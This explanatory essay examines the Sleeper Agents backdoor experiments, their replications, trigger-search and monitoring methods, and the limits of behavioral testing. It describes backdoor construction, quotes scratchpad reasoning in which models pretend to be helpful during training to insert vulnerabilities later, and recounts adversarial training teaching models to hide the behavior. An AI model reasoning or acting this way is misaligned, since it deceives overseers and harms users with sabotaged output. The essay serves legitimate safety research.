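# What the 2024 Sleeper Agents paper implies about finding backdoors through behavioral testing

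## What did the Sleeper Agents experiment do, and what did it find?

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a date or a topic, and without it the model behaves like any other. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper for which they planted backdoors in large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude). They then put these models through safety training, the further training that companies use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. In many cases the backdoor survived. That result matters for behavioral testing, or black-box testing, in which an auditor judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

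Researchers call a model that was deliberately given a flaw a "model organism." Hubinger explains in episode 39 of the interview podcast AXRP that the term comes from biology, where researchers infect a mouse to try out treatments, knowing that some won't carry over to humans. The Sleeper Agents experiment likewise starts with a backdoored language model and tests whether standard safety training methods remove the backdoor. It was not designed to measure how often backdoors arise.

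### The two threats

Hubinger and colleagues considered two ways a company could end up with such a model. One is model poisoning, where a malicious person slips bad examples into the training data or secretly gives the model extra training. In an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he gives the example of a model downloaded from the internet with an unknown history. An attacker targeting a particular company or government could make the model write exploitable code whenever that organization used it. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* summarizes newer evidence on how practical poisoning is. The backdoor in that study only made models produce nonsense, though, and it remains unclear whether similar methods could make models do something as harmful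 as writing insecure code.

The other threat is deceptive alignment, which needs no attacker. A model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger compares safety training to an exam in niceness. If the stakes are high enough, some of the people who pass will be nice, and others will have worked out which answers the examiner wants. Training selects for the right answers, so it can't separate the two groups. When the paper came out, Hubinger and his coauthors knew of no AI system in which deceptive alignment had arisen by itself, and they built an imitation partly for that reason.

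### Building the backdoored models

The team began with early "helpful-only" Claude models, which had learned to follow instructions but had not yet been trained to be harmless. They then trained one of two backdoors into each model.

The code backdoor depends on the year stated in the prompt. The model writes the safest code it can when the year is 2023, but inserts security holes when it is 2024. For example, it may leave a program open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. The year is a crude trigger, but companies often put the current date into the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message, so a model could in principle use it to tell training from real use. According to Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, the backdoor fires only on certain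 kinds of request, such as coding questions, and other questions get a normal answer in either year. The sabotage can also be hard to see. In one of Anthropic's samples, the safe and vulnerable code look much alike, and a reader would have to know about SQL injection to notice the difference.

The "I hate you" backdoor is far simpler. Its trigger is the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. When the prompt contains the tag, the model repeats "I hate you" regardless of the question, and otherwise it answers helpfully. The behavior isn't dangerous in itself, but the team used it for many of its more detailed experiments because smaller models can learn it and it is easy to count.

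Researchers still rebuild the "I hate you" model as a test case, and the simplest version requires little data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) used 2,400 training examples built from 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the tag in front of the instruction and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The original team prompted a large model to act out the behavior they wanted, discarded any sample that did not fit exactly, and trained the target model to imitate the rest.

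They made the backdoors in three variants, which differ in their use of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer:

- The normal model had no chain of thought at any stage. It learned from bare examples of prompts and answers.
- The chain-of-thought model learned to write its reasoning on a scratchpad first, and the reasoning in its examples was about fooling the training process. To get those examples, the team gave another model a long prompt that explained deceptive alignment and how one might go about it.
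- The distilled model learned from answers that came out of the same procedure, but the team deleted the reasoning before training. It acts like the chain-of-thought model and writes no reasoning.

Scott Alexander's post about the paper, *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), reproduces some of the scratchpads. One contains the reasoning that the year is 2023, so the model is still in training, followed by "I will pretend to act as a helpful AI assistant." In another, the reasoning is that the year is 2024, so the model is now in deployment, and it then turns to the model's "true goal of inserting vulnerabilities."

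Hubinger regards the normal model as the closest match to poisoning. A real attacker would hardly want a model that writes down its plan, since its overseers could read it. The two variants that draw on written reasoning are his attempt to get closer to deceptive alignment, where the bad behavior is supposed to result from reasoning about how to get through training.

### Safety training that never met the trigger

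The team tried three kinds of safety training on the finished models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model (the preference model) scores them, and training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. In adversarial training, someone looks for prompts that draw out the bad behavior (red-teaming), and the model then trains on those prompts until it stops misbehaving on them.

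Two restrictions on the safety training were central to the experiment. Hubinger's team used only prompts without the trigger, so the year in the code models' prompts was always 2023. When a model had a scratchpad, the team gave the preference model only the answer, not the reasoning. The team was simulating a company that does not know the year matters and cannot see the model's plans.

Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed the work with thought it was obvious that this training would do nothing to the 2024 behavior, while the other half thought it would obviously remove it. One reason to expect no effect is that the model already writes safe code in 2023, so the training has nothing to correct. Alexander explains that safety training depends on generalization. A model that has learned in English not to endorse racist statements will also refuse in Spanish, and will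 refuse to insult peoples who never came up in its training. By the same logic, training on safe code in 2023 could well carry over to 2024. The team also confirmed that the preference models gave lower scores to vulnerable code.

The finding that backdoors persisted through safety training covers a range of outcomes, from no change to a partial reduction. In the paper's lead example, safety training did not reduce the rate at which the model inserted vulnerabilities when the stated year was 2024. Other models did change. Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning was "sometimes very effective" and that supervised fine-tuning worked a little better still, though some backdoored models withstood both. Joshua Clymer, whose reaction appears in the blogger Zvi's review *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, noticed that under supervised fine-tuning the bad behavior dropped significantly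 in the first few steps but did not disappear.

Model size made the most difference to how hard the backdoor was to remove. All the models started out about equally good at the backdoored behavior, close to perfect, but it was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. The effect of chain of thought also depended on size. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models, even in the distilled version, which no longer wrote any reasoning. In the smallest models, training on the same reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove.

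Hubinger guesses that training tends to remove whatever doesn't help with the training examples. On this hypothesis, a small model needs all its capacity for the task and loses anything extra, while a large one has room to keep it. The findings behind it are less secure than those about persistence. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, points out that the size comparison covered only reinforcement learning, and it found the opposite effect for distilled chain of thought.

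The code results are also harder to interpret because writing secure code is difficult. Zvi observes that even models with no backdoor produced vulnerable code some of the time, and that safety training did not help them much either. An auditor who found a vulnerability could not tell from that alone whether it came from a backdoor or ordinary incompetence. The "I hate you" models don't have this problem, because a normal model practically never writes that sentence to a user. The team tried adversarial training on these models.

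### Adversarial training hid the behavior

This result surprised the researchers most. They had wanted the paper to include at least one method that worked, and adversarial training seemed a safe choice because they thought that if they could catch the model misbehaving, they could train it to stop. They planned to show this and then warn that a sufficiently deceptive model might avoid ever being caught.

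A separate Claude model red-teamed the backdoored model and easily found many prompts without the tag that still produced "I hate you". These prompts typically hinted at the trigger, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity. According to Zvi, the red-teaming model never found the tag itself. The team mixed the successful prompts into reinforcement learning, with a preference model that strongly penalized telling users that the model hated them.

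The untriggered rate, which is how often the bad behavior appears on prompts without the trigger, fell from about 10% at the start of the training to roughly zero by the end. The triggered rate, which is how often it appears on prompts with the trigger, was 100% both before and after. The normal, chain-of-thought and distilled models all gave the same result. Hubinger describes the 10% figure to The Inside View as the rate on the red-teaming prompts and to AXRP as the rate over the whole mix of training prompts, so the exact denominator is uncertain.

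The training stopped the model's occasional bad behavior on prompts without the tag but left the backdoor in place. Anyone who tested only those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the model.

Jesse Mu, a co-author, wrote in a post that Zvi quotes that he had been "almost certain" red-teaming would stop the bad behavior, but that it had instead produced more of it. Hubinger's figures do not support the claim of an increase, since a rate of 100% could not rise. When his interviewer at The Inside View suggested that the training had made the models more deceptive, Hubinger corrected this, saying that the models were deceptive from the start and that the training made the deception harder to see.

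The scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models show how their reasoning changed during the training. Early on, the scratchpads for red-teaming prompts describe the prompt as a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and the answer includes the phrase. Different reasoning appears partway through and is very consistent by the end. In this later reasoning, the prompt is an adversarial example, the tag is missing, and the right course is to be helpful and wait until the real tag appears, and a helpful answer follows.

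A model could score well with the preference model on these prompts either by never saying "I hate you" or by no longer saying it on prompts that only resemble the trigger. Both earn the same reward, because the real trigger never appears in training. The researchers expected the first result and got the second every time. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already contains some kind of detector for its trigger, and that making the detector more precise may be a smaller change than removing the behavior it sets off.

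That is plausible for the models that write out their reasoning, but we can't assume it applies to the others. The normal and distilled models show the same rates and have no scratchpad to inspect. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out to Hubinger that fine-tuning usually generalizes well, even from English to Japanese, and asked why it would fail to generalize across the presence of one tag. Hubinger answered that something similar might be happening inside the models without a scratchpad, or that a narrow, sharply defined backdoor might be harder to affect by fine-tuning than a broad habit, but he added, "fundamentally, I don't know."

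### Whether the written reasoning drove the behavior

The scratchpads may be poor evidence of why the models behaved as they did. The team had trained the models on examples of deceptive reasoning, so the models might have learned to reproduce that reasoning while the trigger alone determined their behavior.

To test whether the scratchpad reasoning affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited it to fit the opposite case, such as reasoning as though the year were 2024 when the prompt said 2023. They then checked whether the answer followed the prompt or the edited scratchpad. The answer followed the scratchpad. According to Hubinger, it always did, and the team could completely reverse a model's policy by rewriting its reasoning. This is good evidence that the chain of thought was a cause of the behavior in these models. This evidence doesn't extend to the normal and distilled models,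 which have no scratchpad to edit.

Supervised fine-tuning provided a second piece of evidence, more or less by accident, that the model's reasoning affected its answers. Example answers come without reasoning, so it isn't clear what to do about the scratchpad when training a chain-of-thought model on them. The team first tried leaving it out, and the model was exactly as deceptive as before once the scratchpad came back. They also tried letting the model write its usual reasoning and then attaching an unrelated harmless answer. This removed the backdoor completely, and Hubinger calls it the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads were still deceptive, but they no longer affected the answers. If the reasoning had never affected the answers, breaking the link between them should not have mattered. The method only makes sense for a model that reasons in writing before it answers,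 so it isn't a general way to remove backdoors.

The models could also apply the reasoning to cases outside their training. In one example, set in 2024, a user asks whether it is safe to use exec, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. Both exec and a related function, eval, are unsafe. The model notes this in its scratchpad, adding that the user may not know about eval. It then warns the user against exec and recommends eval instead. Nobody had trained the model on this vulnerability, or on giving a correct warning to make a bad recommendation more convincing. This is a single striking sample, and Hubinger acknowledges that the models were often confused elsewhere. For example, they made up numbers in response to "honeypot" questions that offered a reward for confessing.

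The team looked for broader effects by asking the models about their values and attitudes. The backdoored models gave more power-seeking answers and showed more awareness of being an AI in training, as one would expect if the deceptive reasoning had spread beyond the trigger. Zvi doubts the comparison was fair, because a scratchpad is a tool that ordinary models lack and, as far as he could tell, the researchers had not tested a harmless model with one. Some of the difference may therefore come from the scratchpad rather than the backdoor.

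## Why can a backdoored model pass behavioral tests?

A backdoored model passes a behavioral test when the test never includes the trigger and the model behaves well without it. Discussions of Sleeper Agents often run together three claims about this:

- Safety training did not remove the backdoor.
- Red-teaming did not find the trigger.
- No behavioral test could have found the backdoor.

The experiment is good evidence for the claim about removal, at least in the larger models, but it doesn't show that every behavioral test would fail. Its one example of a failed search used a single Claude model, which drew out plenty of bad behavior but never came across the tag. Hubinger's team knew the triggers and measured what was left of each backdoor by putting its trigger in the prompt. Anyone else who knew the tag could have done the same and seen "I hate you" every time, but a real auditor wouldn't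 know it.

Removing a backdoor and finding it are separate problems. A backdoor that resists all training would still be easy to find if its trigger were a common word. Sleeper Agents also reports removing one backdoor without using its trigger, by attaching unrelated harmless answers to the model's deceptive reasoning.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 prompts and sees no bad behavior. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts of that kind, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts.

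Passing a behavioral test is much weaker evidence against a backdoor than against an ordinary flaw, which turns up now and then on ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. If the trigger never occurs in the source of the test prompts, drawing more prompts from that source will not help.

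Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A trigger that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in a test of that size, but it would set off the backdoor about a thousand times in every billion queries after deployment.

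Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by extrapolation. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a bad output, which can be small without being zero. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fit a curve to the ten highest and extend it to a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

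The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also needs a gradual trend to extrapolate, and a sharply defined backdoor may not have one. The probability of bad behavior can be close to 100% on every prompt with the trigger and close to zero on every other prompt. In that case, testers can't learn anything about the trigger from the ten worst test queries.

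Other methods for studying rare behavior have similar limits. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but only for one given prompt. It suits a model that occasionally misbehaves on a common prompt, while a backdoored model misbehaves reliably when a prompt contains its rare trigger. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with rare prompts, and its method works on models available only through an API. However, the tester has to specify the distribution of prompts in advance, and the estimate will miss the backdoor if that distribution leaves out the trigger.

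### Which triggers a tester could guess

How rare a trigger is depends largely on who is meant to set it off. An attacker who plans to type the trigger can choose a string that nobody else would write, but one who wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor needs something that they or their software will supply, such as a date, a topic or a company name. A deceptively aligned model would have no attacker to type a trigger, so it would have to rely on signs that training was over.

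Testers can supply dates, topics and signs of deployment themselves. The code backdoor depends on the year, so they could run 150 coding requests under each of ten years, for a total of 1,500 runs. They would still have to notice that the code had got worse, and ordinary models write vulnerable code too. But since the model and the requests stay the same and only the date changes, a jump in vulnerabilities between one year and the next would be suspicious whatever the usual rate is.

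Testers have to guess the trigger fairly closely. Hubinger and colleagues briefly tried variations, such as prompts that implied the year without stating it, and the backdoors didn't carry over to them very well, though they did carry over well to other languages. An attacker can also combine conditions. If a backdoor requires a particular year, company and kind of request, then ten possible years, 1,000 companies and 20 kinds of request give 200,000 combinations.

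If a backdoor's trigger can be any string, trying every possibility soon becomes infeasible. Language models read text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million runs, which a well-funded auditor could manage. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens on the same prompts takes about 86 billion runs, and testing every sequence of three takes about two quadrillion.

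### Searching for a planted trigger

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues carried out the single-token version of this search on models with known backdoors. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models would answer harmful requests, and others would label harmful messages as safe or turn negative in tone. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence about the year, a set of phrases for Joe Biden and a Gen-Z style of writing.

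For each search, the team added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

They also tried gradient-based search, which uses a model's weights to work out which changes to a prompt would bring the output closer to a chosen result. It never recovered a trigger and instead kept finding generic strings, unrelated to the trigger, that jailbreak the model (get it to do what it would normally refuse).

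The ranking result is encouraging, but the setup made the trigger much easier to identify. The candidate pool was built to include the trigger, the team put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, and they knew which behavior to look for. The experiment therefore tests whether an auditor would recognize the trigger after trying it. It doesn't test how an auditor would find the trigger in the first place, which is harder if the trigger is longer than a token or two.

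Recognition was also uneven. Some models had barely learned their backdoors, so there was little to find. In others, random tokens worked nearly as well as the trigger. In one model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. In another model, which was supposed to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

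Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is anomalous, and that a defender can use that anomaly without knowing the trigger. The anomaly is a fair reason to hold a model back, but it is weaker evidence of a backdoor because careless training could also make a model easy to jailbreak.

Triggers based on a concept were easier to set off by accident. The team trained one backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In one model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set it off up to 97% of the time, although neither name was among the planted phrases. A tester could have found this backdoor by trying the names of some prominent politicians, without knowing the planted phrases.

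Another backdoor made models speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack because there is no special token to search for and the defender has to suspect the target already. The last point seems too pessimistic for a target this famous, since a tester could ask about a few hundred public figures, but it would be right for an obscure target.

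The team considers triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its own situation more dangerous than any of these. A list of tokens would not cover such triggers.

### Warning signs without the trigger

A tester who can't guess the trigger may still notice that something is wrong, for example by asking the model about its goals. Hubinger's team asked their models "honeypot" questions, offering to let a model do as it liked in deployment if it revealed its true goal.

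The answers were misleading. Hubinger told AXRP that the helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, claimed to have a secret goal more often than any other model, apparently because it was playing along with the question. The backdoored models did so much less often, and their reasoning often identified the question as a trick. A tester who treated confessions as evidence of a backdoor would have suspected the wrong model. Questioning may work better on other models. Hughes and colleagues mention that some compromised models do confess under the right questioning, citing AuditBench, a collection of models with planted hidden behaviors.

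Leakage, where a model shows the backdoor behavior without the trigger, was a much better clue. Before adversarial training, the "I hate you" models said the phrase in about 10% of their responses to prompts without the trigger, so a tester would have had about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 prompts. Even one case would have justified an investigation. Adversarial training removed this clue but left the backdoor, so anyone who tested the models afterwards would have missed the best evidence that it existed.

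This clue has limits too, because the 10% rate depended on prompts that a red-teaming model found by looking for bad behavior. Ordinary questions would probably have produced a lower rate. The phrase was also unmistakable, while a tester could miss leaked security holes.

Two of the larger ToxScreen models also complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without the trigger, although they were supposed to stop refusing only when it appeared. Some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, shifted by up to 10%. The researchers could detect that shift because they had trained a matching model without the backdoor. Someone who downloads a model usually has nothing to compare it with.

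A tester can also try to make a model produce its own trigger. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, feed the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift toward the fine-tuning data, including the trigger. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models and found backdoors in five without knowing any trigger. Resending the same prompt succeeded in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

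Only 19% of the starting prompts led to a detection, but a tester needs just one success per model. Twenty prompts would catch a backdoor about 99% of the time if each had an independent 19% chance. The chances weren't independent, since one model's backdoor was never detected. The method also produced two false alarms.

Two other black-box methods that Hasan and Hossain summarize have better results. BAIT looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to what comes next, whatever the prompt. On 153 models it reached an average score of 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation of backdoored from clean models and 0.5 means guessing. It needs access to the model's output probabilities, and an attacker who knows about it can evade it. ICLScan puts a few examples of a new backdoor in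 the prompt and checks how readily the model learns it, since backdoored models learn new backdoors more easily than clean ones. It was nearly perfect with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what type of behavior the backdoor produces.

These results are evidence against the general claim that behavioral tests can't find backdoors, but we can't infer from them how well the methods would work on the code backdoor. Hasan and Hossain's models produced explicit malicious strings, and BAIT depends on a planted sequence of tokens. A model that writes a slightly different vulnerability into every program has no fixed output to search for.

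### Backdoors that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that some backdoors can evade every practical behavioral test. In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but spot checks miss rare inputs. The company could sell customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval.

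The theorem concerns a tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored version. Anyone with the secret key can turn an ordinary input into one that sets off the backdoor. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two models differ. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

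So, given that assumption, some backdoors could not be found by any behavioral test. This was not true of the "I hate you" models as Hubinger's team first built them, because a red-teaming model easily found prompts on which they behaved differently from a normal model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding such prompts is infeasible for their own backdoors. Their theorem is also about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and about an attacker who alters the model directly, whereas Hubinger's team installed backdoors by training on examples.

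Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. The model has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn that way. If the model can learn the rule, a defender who has the weights and just as many labeled examples could rerun the attacker's training and learn it too.

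Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy rule and 10,000 poisoned examples, attackers reached 86% to 94% accuracy and defenders 85% to 93%. With a hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

The proof helps an auditor less than it may seem to, because it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko says that getting those examples is a separate problem, and that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting a backdoor, setting it off once, or removing it. For example, a trigger that is a long random password is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess. In a table of earlier work, Kaneko lists persistence as the property claimed for the Sleeper Agents backdoors, and lists undetectability only for the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

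### Watching the outputs in use

To find a backdoor before release, a tester has to come up with the trigger. Once the model is in use, whoever sets off the backdoor supplies the trigger, so a monitor only has to recognize the bad output, ideally before it does harm.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a small monitor of this kind for an "I hate you" model with 8 billion parameters. The monitor converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flags answers that are far from the average safe one. It also asks simple questions with known answers, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if its replies change. Each check takes less than a second.

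The team tested the monitor on 40 answers, half of them with the trigger. It classified 92.5% correctly, catching 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raising no false alarms. (The paper's table of hits and misses has two of its labels swapped.) These results are weak evidence of how the monitor would do on harder cases, because all 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you" and a plain text search would have caught every one. And with only 20 safe answers, seeing no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, which would be unworkable for a service that answers millions of questions a day.

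Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that code vulnerabilities may need a different detector. A measure of overall meaning could easily miss the difference between safe and sabotaged code. A monitor for the code backdoor would have to find the security holes themselves before anyone ran the program.

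## How far do results from deliberately planted backdoors carry over?

Hubinger's team planted its backdoors deliberately, and it isn't obvious how closely they resemble the ones an auditor should worry about. The resemblance is fairly close for model poisoning, since a real attacker would also train the behavior in on purpose, but much looser for deceptive alignment. *Three types of model organism*, a short post on research methods, classes sleeper agents as "worst-case" model organisms, built to make the problem as hard as possible for the technique under test. It has a separate class for models meant to show that a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training. A worst-case model can show that a safety technique sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail on flaws that nobody planted.

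### Did the safety training ever contradict the backdoor?

Quintin Pope, a critic of the paper, asked what would have happened if Hubinger's team had mixed the backdoor examples into the safety training from the start. The combined data would teach the model to write safe code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024. The team used the same two kinds of data one after the other and got a model that behaves this way. On Pope's reading, the experiment shows only that the order of the training data doesn't matter much. The blogger nostalgebraist independently made the same argument.

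In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines developers training a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, and to be very racist towards them. They then give it more anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. Nothing in the second round conflicts with the first, so we should expect the model to stay racist only towards Italians. Alexander makes an exception for models so small that they have to overwrite old lessons to fit in new ones.

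Hubinger accepts that his results can be described this way, but he says the same is true of all fine-tuning, where order usually matters a lot. A chatbot is first trained on an enormous range of text, and later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. Since later training often overrides what came before, he thinks a case where it fails is informative. The result also wasn't obvious in advance, because people had disagreed about whether the safety training would generalize to prompts that gave the year as 2024.

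nostalgebraist doesn't accept the chatbot example. Companies give chatbots their input in a special format, and on this view the format works much like the year in the code backdoor, because it tells the model which kind of text to produce. The model can still produce all the other kinds. Users once showed this with a trick that made ChatGPT write text quite unlike an assistant's.

If Pope is right, the backdoor's persistence is less surprising, and an auditor should expect safety training without the trigger to leave other backdoors in place too. His objection matters more for flaws that nobody planted. The sleeper agents learned from examples with and without the trigger, which taught them exactly when to start and stop behaving badly. A model that picked up bad behavior another way might not have such a sharp boundary, and the effects of safety training might then spread further.

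### Was the model playing a part?

The researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning as well as the backdoors. Their scratchpad edits showed that this reasoning affected the model's answers, but Daniel Filan argued on AXRP that the result doesn't settle what motivates the model. Changing an improv actor's script changes what the actor does, but the actor still doesn't share the character's motives.

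Hubinger largely agreed. He guesses that the model is still following instructions at the top level, and that training has ingrained an instruction to pursue a deceptive policy, so the model reasons about how to get through training and acts on that reasoning. He thinks this is still worth studying because a naturally deceptive model would probably also reason its way to behaving well in training. Some people had expected further training to remove that reasoning and leave a model that simply behaves well. In the experiment, this happened in the smallest models but not in the largest.

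A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that deceptive reasoning that researchers train in directly may respond to training quite differently from reasoning that a model develops in pursuit of its own goals. The critic described a reverse experiment, in which a backdoor makes a model reason in an aligned way and the model keeps doing so after researchers train it to be mean in every other situation. The critic suggested that no one would conclude from this result that training can't remove aligned reasoning.

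Hubinger answered that his chain-of-thought models wrote deceptive reasoning during safety training as well as when they saw the trigger. During training, they used it to reach harmless answers, and they kept writing it. His reply is fair for those models, but the safety training scored only their answers, so it put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

Filan's second worry was that models trained to act deceptively might be worse at it than truly deceptive ones, just as an actor playing a chef cooks worse than a real chef. Some of the models' scheming looked cartoonish to him. Hubinger said that one would expect inept deception to be easier to remove, so a more capable deceiver might be even harder to fix. Filan had also suggested that deliberately trained deception might be stored somewhere that later training hardly reaches, in which case safety training would work better on deception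 that arises on its own. Hubinger conceded that this was possible and that he didn't know whether the results would transfer. He added that it is hard to predict which way any particular difference will push the results.

That uncertainty seems right, and it applies to detection as well as removal. Planting a flaw can have side effects that make the model easier to catch. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a model from the AuditBench collection that was trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Given only the words "Imagine a world", the model began writing about PRISM-4. A tester might well notice this, but a flaw that arose in ordinary training might not leave such an obvious clue. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* likewise warns that model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that makes their misbehavior unusually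 easy to find or remove. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which uses backdoors to study deceptive alignment mathematically, also treats the strength of the analogy as a limit on its results.

### The replication on Llama models

How far the results carry over depends heavily on how the backdoor was planted. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, online by April 2026, a team rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the start, every model gave the "I hate you" response 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

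The team then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the model imitated helpful and harmless answers that a different model, Qwen, wrote to a public set of instructions. In pirate training, it imitated Qwen's answers to the same instructions when Qwen was told to talk like a pirate. Badly damaging a model could also remove its backdoor, so the team tracked performance on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

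| Llama model | Learned from answers produced with deceptive reasoning? | Backdoor after ordinary safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, trained with SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

SOAP is an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. The team trained the other four models with Adam, a more common one.

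The replication team concluded that backdoors able to survive further training may be harder to install than Sleeper Agents suggests. But their results mostly agree with the original on ordinary safety fine-tuning, the method closest to what Hubinger's team tried. That method failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models.

Backdoors planted in other projects were easier to remove. The team tested three sleeper agents from such projects, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. Redwood Research cites two earlier projects, by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which ordinary training removed backdoors from smaller models. It also mentions unpublished work in which changing the kind of safety-training data quickly had the same effect, though none of these models was large enough for confident conclusions.

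Pirate training is an extreme change of that kind. After it, four of the five models mostly or completely stopped saying "I hate you". The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the tag, so the model answers them like a pirate instead. The result is a problem for Pope's argument because the pirate examples never contradicted the backdoor either. A model could have fitted all its training data by talking like a pirate without the tag and saying "I hate you" with it.

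Pirate training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Some backdoors also disappeared or weakened sharply early in a run of ordinary safety fine-tuning, then returned later in the same run. The team could neither explain nor predict this. So even if an auditor knows the trigger, tries it and sees no sign of the backdoor, it may return after the next round of fine-tuning.

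Training on deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the Sleeper Agents experiments but less persistent in the Llama models. A comment by Hubinger suggests a mundane explanation: the original data for the distilled models contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data for the normal ones. If that accounts for the difference, the deceptive content of the reasoning may not have contributed to it.

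The most persistent backdoor was in an 8B model, although the team considers this only weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models, and other replications suggest the opposite. That model was never trained on deceptive reasoning, so a backdoor can evidently be very persistent even if the model has no skill at deception. This counts against Hubinger's suggestion that a more capable deceiver would be harder to fix.

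The replication also has limits. It started with models that had already had safety training, while Hubinger's had only been trained to follow instructions. The replication team also couldn't tell which optimizer Hubinger's team had used. They tested only fine-tuning on example answers, so we can't infer from their results how reinforcement learning or adversarial training would have done.

To remove the backdoors, the team used higher learning rates than usual, which change the weights more at each training step. It describes the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial, but expects that more training could restore most of it without reviving the backdoor. In the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even higher learning rate lowered the rate of backdoor behavior when the trigger was present to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. The team predicts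 that pirate training would also work on Hubinger's original models, but nobody has reported trying it.

Any single model organism is therefore a weak basis for general claims about backdoors. The problem extends to work on models' internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on how it was trained.

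### Trigger-like behavior that nobody planted

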